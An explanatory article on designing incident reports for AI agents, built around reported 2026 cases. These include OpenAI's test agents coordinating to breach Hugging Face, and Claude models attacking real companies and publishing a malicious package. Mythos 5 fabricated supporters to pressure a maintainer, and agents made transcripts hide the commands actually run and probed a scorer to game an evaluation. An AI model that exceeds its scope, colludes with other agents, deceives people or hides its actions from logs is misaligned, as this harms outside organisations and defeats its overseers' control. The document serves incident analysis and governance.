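# Incident reports for AI agents: the fields a common format would need

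## What an incident report on an AI agent is for

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through an outside tool and uses the result to choose the next, with little human direction. An incident report on an agent is a written account of an event in which the agent caused harm, could have caused harm, or did something the organisation running it did not intend. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have well-established systems for such reports, but there is no well-established system for AI agents and no agreement yet on what a report should contain.

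Companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), and governments want that to change. The best-known incident is the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months earlier, the US standards agency NIST had gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents. Their recommendations included common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

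### One task from instruction to result

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the example of a customer support agent that looks up shoppers' past orders to give them personal advice. Suppose a customer asks it which ink cartridge to buy. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and limits. It joins her question to the shop's standing instructions and passes both to the model. The model writes reasoning text to the effect that the answer depends on her printer and that her order history should show which one she owns. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside function, in this case a query to the order database with her customer number. The harness runs the query and returns the result to the model, which either makes another call or writes the answer. The trace is the ordered record of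 all this (inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, results).

In the example, the database sometimes rejects the agent's query because the agent has sent too many, and the agent then gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only a vague answer and might reasonably conclude that the model performs poorly, but anyone with the trace can see the rejected query.

Most agents do far more than this between one human instruction and the next. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on agents need. They start from a European Union definition in which agents fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks. A goal takes many steps, so a report on an agent incident needs to cover a sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory use, whereas a report on an older AI system could often include just one input and one output. SC World,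 a security trade publication, warns that an agent can make hundreds of calls within seconds, too many for anyone to reconstruct by hand.

The shop's agent might also have a second tool, which issues refunds. Its account can refund any order in full, but the shop meant it to refund only postage on late parcels. The agent's permissions are what its account technically allows, and its authorised scope is what the shop, as operator, meant it to do. If the agent refunds a television, it exceeds its scope but stays within its permissions, and the payment system records an ordinary refund. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a similar case in which a purchasing agent meant to compare offers places an order.

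Whether the refunded television counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many AI laws borrow, defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm, such as injury, property damage, a breach of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, and uses "hazard" for a flaw in a system before anything has happened. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI system crosses its operator's limits, whether or not anyone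 outside is affected. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. This is a hazard at most under the OECD's definition, a near miss under Wei and Heim's, and probably a full incident under the US agencies'. Three registries, each using a different one of these definitions, could all record the case correctly and still publish totals that can't be compared.

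The usual remedy is a schema, an agreed list of fields with the meaning and permitted values of each. For example, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a dataset of publicly known incidents, has a field for realised harm that is true only when a real party experienced the reported consequence. A researcher's demonstration against a live product is marked false if it affected no real party. Readers may disagree with this definition, but they can see how it classifies incidents.

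### Four uses that want different reports

What all this reporting is supposed to achieve remains undefined, Pustozerova and colleagues note. At least four uses compete for the same document.

The most urgent purpose is to warn the people affected. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to know when the agent was there, which accounts or keys it used, what it copied or changed, and whether it can still get in. The company needs this within hours, even if the first version turns out to be partly wrong. At this point, times and account identifiers matter much more than the model's name or the cause, because the evidence is split between two parties. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the trace, while the affected company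 has the audit logs of the systems the agent touched. Neither can match its records to the other's without details that appear in both.

Disclosure currently takes far longer than hours. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported agent incidents, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure as 70 days. The TechRadar piece reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that a fabricated tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A reporting form could not have helped in Philadelphia during those 72 days, because nobody knew there was anything to report. The Australian delay could be due to slow detection, slow notification or both. A report that gives the times of discovery and notification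 separately would show which.

Finding causes takes longer, weeks at least, and needs much more material: the full instructions, whatever the agent retrieved, every tool call with its arguments and response, the exact versions of the model and harness, and the state of the tools at the time. Summaries by type of harm are close to useless for this. Ezell and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars. Two crashes involve the same vehicle and similar injuries, but one follows unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database organised by harm and broad technical cause may file them together, although the repairs have little in common. The shop's agent presents the same problem on a smaller scale, because "poor advice" could be caused by the model, the instructions or the query limit.

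A statistician who wants to count and compare incidents needs a few fields, the same ones from everybody, with fixed values, and can wait a year for them. *The Agent Incident Registry* grades autonomy on four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous, by the most independent action the agent actually took, and its coding rules expressly exclude product marketing as a basis. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to hold a good number of cases, since a rare combination of entries can identify the company behind it. This is sensible for statistics and privacy, but it removes most of what an investigator looking for causes would read first. Some of the fields needed for counting are also mostly missing today. Only 12% of incidents in Manifold's ledger came with the exact model and version, without which nobody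 can tell whether five odd events involve five systems or one.

Incident reports also help hold someone to account. A regulator or a court wants to know who set the task, who granted the permissions, when the operator found out and whom it told. With agents, it is harder to establish who acted, because one agent can hand work to another, and an agent may act with a particular user's access or under its own identity. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a report to give the identity behind each tool call and the whole chain of delegation back to whoever started it. This process can take years, and legal proceedings may require verifiable evidence, which means someone must be able to show that the record is unaltered.

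Accountability and learning are the two purposes that conflict most. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that systems built to serve both are rare, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Pustozerova and colleagues give European aviation as a counterexample, where the law requires people to report and also protects them from punishment for reporting. Either way, a warning, a statistical entry and a court exhibit can all draw on a common list of fields, provided that the list specifies which fields each reader gets and when.

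### Where the familiar forms fall short

Organisations can already use two kinds of incident form. Security teams report attacks, so their form has fields for an attacker, a vulnerability and an affected asset. People who track the harms of AI products use a form built around the product, the harm and the victim.

The visa applications incident fits the security form poorly. There was no attacker, and the account describes no vulnerability, only a government website that accepted a submission. The website was the affected asset, and its owner says it was never compromised. The harm form fits little better, because the product was a model under test, no application went through, and the victim is at most an official who had to weed out the entries. Both forms could be nearly blank and still truthful. Neither has a natural place for the facts that someone running a similar test would want: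 the task was to use a practice copy of the site, the copy failed to load, the agent could reach the live site, and this happened in two separate months.

The sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) is a careful example of the harm type. It has fields for model name and version, intended use, actual use, impacted parties and suspected contributing factors. The tick-boxes for intended use range from facial recognition to content generation, but there is none for an agent that acts through software tools. Autonomy and connections to tools appear only as suggested topics in a free-text box on "deployment configuration", so the amount of detail will vary widely between reporters.

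Security forms are also difficult to apply to agents because agents usually hold valid credentials. Monitoring software raises an alarm at unusual volume or speed, or at a known pattern of attack, and SC World observes that an agent can exceed its task while all its activity looks normal to such software. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue in advance the non-human identities (service accounts, keys, delegation tokens) that an AI system acts through. Without that list, a responder may struggle even to identify which agent made a given call.

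The security form is still useful for agents. Many agent incidents have an attacker, typically one who plants instructions in an email or a web page for the agent to read, and Pustozerova and colleagues write mainly about those incidents. An agent that nobody attacked can also break into another company's system, which is a conventional security incident for that company. NIST is considering a revision of its incident-response guidance with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The division is reasonable, but some agent incidents will belong in both parts, and the reports on them will need at least a shared reference number.

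Reproducing the incident is a problem for both forms. When ordinary software has a fault, engineers try to make it happen again. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a second run may go fine and prove nothing. The agent's surroundings also change. If someone had repeated the visa test on a day when the practice form loaded, the model might well have filled it in and stopped. Ezell and colleagues ask for the model version, the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much the outputs vary) so that investigators can try to reconstruct the incident. Even then, the material the agent read may be gone unless someone saved it before knowing it would matter. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context may exist only while the agent is running.

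### Log, investigation file and report

"The record" of an incident can mean any of three documents. The raw log is the data the system records automatically while the agent runs, whether or not there is an incident. The internal investigation file is put together afterwards and contains extracts from the log, interviews, attempted reconstructions and failed theories. The report is a selection from that file for a particular reader.

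Ezell and colleagues distinguish logs from reports by how sensitive the information is. A report can include redacted logs and basic facts about the model and its tools, while the developer keeps the complete inputs and outputs for investigators who ask for them. This works only if the developer still has the log when investigators ask. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. An operator on the 30-day default would have had no log left to examine in a case that took 72 days to surface.

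Withholding the full log is legitimate, both to protect customers' privacy and to guard against deliberate attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who provokes an incident at a company with a duty to report, solely to force it to disclose confidential information. But excerpts will contain any errors in the parts of the log they come from. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may tamper with its own logs, which is a good reason to check the trace against records the agent could not write to, such as those of the system it acted on.

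Pustozerova and colleagues want all of the model's reasoning text saved. SC World counters that most AI systems in commercial use do not expose it, so programmes that require it will not be able to collect it. Both can be right, because the developer may hold reasoning text that the operator never sees. Where the text does exist, it may not match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge. It should be kept in the file as a lead, and a report that relies on it should label it as the model's output and keep it separate from the tool calls, which investigators can check against other systems' logs.

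An empty field in a published report can mean that nobody logged the fact, that the investigators looked but could not establish it, or that they know it but the company has withheld it. In Manifold's ledger, 24% of incidents had a fully disclosed root cause. For the rest, an outsider often cannot tell whether the company is withholding the cause or never found it. A schema can easily remove that doubt by making "not recorded", "not established" and "withheld" separate permitted values.

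## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a timeline at machine speed

There are three detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, each based on different records. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI, which ran the agents, published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. The *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, appeared the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices.

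### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but all the agents could install software from one shared internal server. OpenAI's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. Unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

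Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for other agents on the shared server. METR counts about 1,200 agents on this message board, out of tens of thousands launched, and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet through the shared server, found Hugging Face users' access keys in public places, and got from there into the company's production systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 production workers (the units that process datasets) and copied four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

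| Moment | Time (UTC) | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| First known file written by an agent to the shared server | 20 April, 07:59 | OpenAI, afterwards |
| First internet access in the July runs | 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI, afterwards |
| First confidential data out of Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI, afterwards; METR estimates about 04:40 |
| Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 13 July | Hugging Face |
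| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Alert at OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation | 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Shutdown of the last known copy from the main model's family | 29 July | OpenAI |

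### Several onsets, several detections

The table has no row for "onset" because the evidence supports several possible dates. After the file of 20 April, an agent posted the first known message to other agents on 12 May, asking for a missing file. Agents used the server to reach the internet on 26 May and gained administrator rights over it on 26 June. METR's investigation starts at 26 June because OpenAI chose that date, but Hugging Face could reasonably start at 11 July. A report needs separate fields for the dates of the first out-of-scope action, the first entry into another organisation's system and the first harm.

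Detection lag, the time between the first out-of-scope action and its discovery by someone able to respond, varies accordingly. For Hugging Face it was at most two and a half days, counting from the first leak. Hugging Face says AI-assisted monitoring led to the discovery but dates the discovery only to "earlier this week", so a more exact lag can't be calculated from its disclosure. For OpenAI, the alert of 19 July came 90 days after the first file, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet in July, and a little over eight days after the first data left Hugging Face.

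The figure of eight days makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had detected agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure that day. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the keys in its response to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's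 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On another reading, OpenAI detected the problem weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the shared server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another.

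If the alert of 27 June counts as discovery, the attack was discovered about a day after the agents gained administrator rights, and the rest of the delay came from a decision. A single "date detected" field would hide that, so the field should be a list of alerts, each with its time, who saw it, what they concluded and what they did. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the decision of 27 June shows that an alert can reach the right people without changing what they do.

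A report also needs to record when containment started and ended. Five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the first steps to stop the evaluation, and in that time agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI blocked new runs of ExploitGym on 20 July, shut down the workloads using the main model's family by 23 July, and found and shut down one more copy on 29 July. An entry of only "contained: 20 July" would be defensible, but it would omit the hours before that date when agents were reading secrets, and the copy still running after it.

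OpenAI also published its account in instalments, with corrections. In its 21 July announcement, covered in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described the stronger of the two models involved as a pre-release model. The August report calls it an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In between, OpenAI added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves the record of what a company knew and when, which a silent edit destroys. Each version of a report should therefore have its own date and a note of what changed.

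### What the 17,600 actions count

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. In a fuller account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported about 17,600 actions over 107.8 hours, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to a shorter period, 11–13 July.

The two periods are compatible because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the agents left on a code sandbox, where they had been active for two days before they got into Hugging Face. The company puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions. The other columns below follow from those totals, assuming each day runs from midnight to midnight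 UTC and a reader spends 30 seconds on each action.

| Date | Actions | Hours covered | Actions per hour | Hours to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21.5 | 175 | 31.5 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 | 47 | 9.5 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 24 | 320 | 64.0 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 24 | 162 | 32.4 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 | 9.4 |
| Total | 17,613 | 107.8 | 163 | 146.8 |

The agents took 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, before the day they entered Hugging Face. The average of 163 an hour is correct but not very informative. A person who reads 120 actions an hour could easily have kept up on 10 July, but keeping up on 11 July would have taken three people working around the clock. A report should give the peak rate and the interval it covers along with the total.

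The total is also a minimum, because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from the sandbox and leaves out most of what the agents did inside OpenAI. Dividing it by 700 gives about 25 actions per attacking agent, which is therefore too low. METR found that most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

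METR's message count depends heavily on the unit. The records it received from the main message board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split to fit the board. After METR grouped the fragments, there were some 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus a few thousand items it could not classify with confidence. Both "1.2 million" and "over 70,000" are accurate counts of the same data. A report that counts actions therefore needs to give the unit, the log the count came from and an estimate of what that log missed.

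At this volume, people work from summaries. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse its whole log and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also lost track of which agent had written one of the passages it quotes. Every statement in a summary should therefore include the identifiers of the raw events behind it. That would make it easy to find out why METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face keys on 10 July while OpenAI counts 14.

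### Clocks and labels

OpenAI's list of events gives times to the minute in UTC. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct times for individual actions with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The estimates seem good when compared with OpenAI's list. METR puts the discovery of the Hugging Face keys at about 09:40 (09:41 in OpenAI's list), the first leak at about 04:40 (04:38) and the first command run on a Hugging Face worker at about 16:00 (16:07).

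Larger gaps arise because the parties define events differently. OpenAI lists the first message on the July board at 16:01 on 8 July. METR says that an agent founded the main board at about 23:00, after discovering seven hours earlier that it could write there and making a number of test entries. OpenAI's "first message" is probably one of those tests. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's account, reports that the earliest recovered command that agents ran with full control of an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34, in a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal. If this is the same sandbox, the accounts differ by seven and a half hours, and neither includes enough information to explain why.

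For each time it gives, a report should include whose system recorded it, the time zone, the precision, and whether the time was read from a log or estimated. It should also define the event being timed, for example as "first message another agent could read" or "first message intended for another agent".

### Seven hundred agents, one incident?

OpenAI's evaluation had launched the agents on the message board separately and was supposed to keep them apart. Because they had not started one another, a field for parent and child agents would not show who directed whom. In software, a parent is a process that starts another process, so the field would suit the helper agents that OpenAI's models can start when they have an official tool for it.

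The agents still gave one another orders. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. A diagram of which process launched which would not show any of these exchanges, so the schema needs one link for "launched by" and another for "received instructions from".

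The links should use identifiers that the harness assigns. Agents on the board chose their own names, and on 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign some messages cryptographically, but METR found at least one case where an agent appeared to trust a signature without checking it.

The number of incidents depends on what a registry counts. It would record 700 if it counted attacking agents and at least four if it counted affected parties. Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents compromised OpenAI, used an account belonging to a customer of a storage service, and broke into the sandbox of Modal's customer. OpenAI treats the June takeover of its shared server and the 19 July break-in as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and says it has no evidence connecting some similar activity on 26 May to that attack.

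However, these events are partly linked. The agents of 19 July ran on a different model, but they regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server. The main attacking model went through part of its training while agents were using the earlier message board, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels.

The most workable rule is probably to keep one main record for each chain of events in which later steps used access or information from earlier ones. Each main record would have a sub-record for each affected party and a field for the number of agents. Under this rule, the attack on Hugging Face is one incident with several victims, and it includes the break-in of 19 July, although OpenAI treats that as separate. Records of incidents connected only through training should just cross-reference each other. Otherwise,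 everything a company's models ever did could count as one incident.

### Reading motive from traces

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's early explanation was that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation problem. METR could explain much more because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning text, as well as the contents of the main message board, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. It traced messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, and so established the number of agents and how they divided the work. It also found that agents near the end of their budgets had agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result.

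The accounts disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's belief that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation by agents who thought Hugging Face might host the reference solutions. OpenAI also says the agents were searching for solutions, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

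The best support for METR's reading is that, within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct proof for any task. They didn't submit these proofs because they had read the ExploitGym paper and, according to their reasoning text, assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the proofs would have received full marks. The agents therefore had little reason to steal the answers, but a good reason to look for information about the scorer.

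METR's figures on motive are weaker evidence. It had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The labellers marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They marked the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to tell apart. The labelling model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had slanted its analysis, and found that it had described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

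The safer conclusion is that agents knew they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for such awareness and often found it. It found no agent that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join. A report's motive field should therefore give a conclusion and its basis: the agent's own words, its actions or a classifier's label, the number of traces examined, and who checked them.

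Agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, but it can't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Those logs may differ from the transcripts METR received, but neither account settles this. A report should state, for every log it relies on, whether the agent could alter that log and who checked.

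METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance, could remove non-public information, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and events after 13 July. METR has therefore not verified what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June or how they handled the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates needed to calculate its detection lag.

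## Tests that reached real systems: recording permissions, scope and tools

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed test before they could attack Hugging Face. Within two weeks of OpenAI admitting its role, Anthropic and the UK government each disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against outsiders. These agents didn't need to break out because they already had internet access, which Anthropic had left open by mistake and the British testers had provided on purpose. An entry such as "unauthorised access to an outside system" would fit both cases without recording this difference, which matters because the two need different fixes.

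### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July and published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security-testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, and Anthropic says that neither company knew this until the July review. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Irregular confirmed that the access was "unintentionally" available.

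Anthropic sometimes calls the error a misunderstanding between the two companies, which would mean they had different ideas of what they had agreed. Elsewhere it calls the error a misconfiguration, which would mean somebody set up the environment wrongly. Neither account makes clear whose job it was to close the connection. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objects that Irregular's post gives no dates, doesn't name who is responsible for the repairs and contains nothing an outside reader could check.

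Four of the six runs involved the model Opus 4.7. It failed to find the flag in its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data from that company. In another run, an unreleased research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and broke into an unrelated company.

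In the last run, Mythos 5 had read that an employee of the fictional company would install a software package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

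On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems, but Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts containing the incident. The detection lag was about seven months.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude believed its targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed Mythos 5 its tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but it had clearly done so for only about 1% during the run itself. Anthropic concludes that the models read the evidence in ways that let them carry on. This explanation may change again, which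 is one reason the decision to report an incident should not depend on the agent's intent.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to hack into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, called cyber classifiers, to measure the most the models could do.

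In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented people to vouch for the code and press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The effort lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. According to OpenAI (2026), it first used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, along with accounts on outside services, and it also exposed a server holding malicious material to the internet. There is no evidence that anyone else's system contacted the server, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

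Agents went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but this figure does not measure how often AI products do so. It is an average over very different models. By subtraction, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and materials in public that later agents found and used. A rate based on the 19 actions would be even more misleading, because most of them belong to one sustained effort.

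The conditions were also very unusual. AISI had told the agents to attack something, with the filters off and internet access on. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The error doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. But customers do not get this combination of settings, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the tests don't show whether the rate in deployed products is high or low.

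An incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, some 1,900 times lower than AISI's 8%, although Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests. Most of the difference is probably because Anthropic counted every run where it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Using that total would make the rate thousands of times lower with no change in what any agent did. A report that gives a count of runs should therefore also explain how they were selected, which models they involved and under what conditions they took place.

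### Five fields for authority

The two cases suggest five separate fields for what an agent was allowed to do and what it did:

- **Permissions granted:** the agent's permissions at the start of the run, and how anyone checked them.
- **Scope authorised:** the authorised scope, and where the operator had written it down before the run.
- **Scope as stated to the agent:** the exact words, and when in the run the agent received them.
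- **Credentials obtained:** each password, key or token the agent found or created during the run, with its source and owner.
- **Access used:** the systems the agent actually entered or acted on.

Any two of these can differ, and which two differ suggests where to look for the cause. The examples below come from the accounts by Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI.

| Fields that differ | Example | Where to look |
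|---|---|---|
| Permissions, authorised scope | Claude had internet access that neither Anthropic nor Irregular intended | Configuration of the environment |
| Permissions, stated scope | Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access | Checks of the prompt against the environment |
| Authorised scope, stated scope | AISI opened the internet for downloading tools but never told agents to use it only for that | Wording of the instructions |
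| Permissions, credentials | Opus 4.6 found a password that gave it administrator rights on a third party's machine | Secrets the machine's owner left exposed |
| Authorised scope, credentials | Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that led to the real internet | Design of the exercise |
| Stated scope, credentials | GPT-5.6 Sol found another agent's token for a service outside the exercise | Clean-up after earlier runs |
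| Credentials, access used | Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for payment services, without success | Controls at the outside service |
| Permissions, access used | In 112 AISI runs, agents had internet access and AISI found no misuse of it | Differences between models and tasks |
| Authorised scope, access used | The research model attacked another company after losing its target | A task that had become impossible |
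| Stated scope, access used | In replays, Mythos 5 often carried on after a reminder of its limits | The model's behaviour |

Several of these differences usually occur in the same incident, so the table alone can't identify the cause. Experiments can help separate their effects. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident many times with small changes to what the agent saw. With no changes, the agent acted on the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site refusing permission reduced the figure to 23%, and in most of those replays the agent only read the site. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. For this model, the missing statement of scope seems to have mattered far more than any confusion over what was real.

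Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder to stay within scope ended its activity in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the agent had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The field for stated scope therefore needs to record when the scope was stated as well as the wording. The percentages are rough, because each replay starts in the middle of a run already full of attacks and another AI model grades the outcome.

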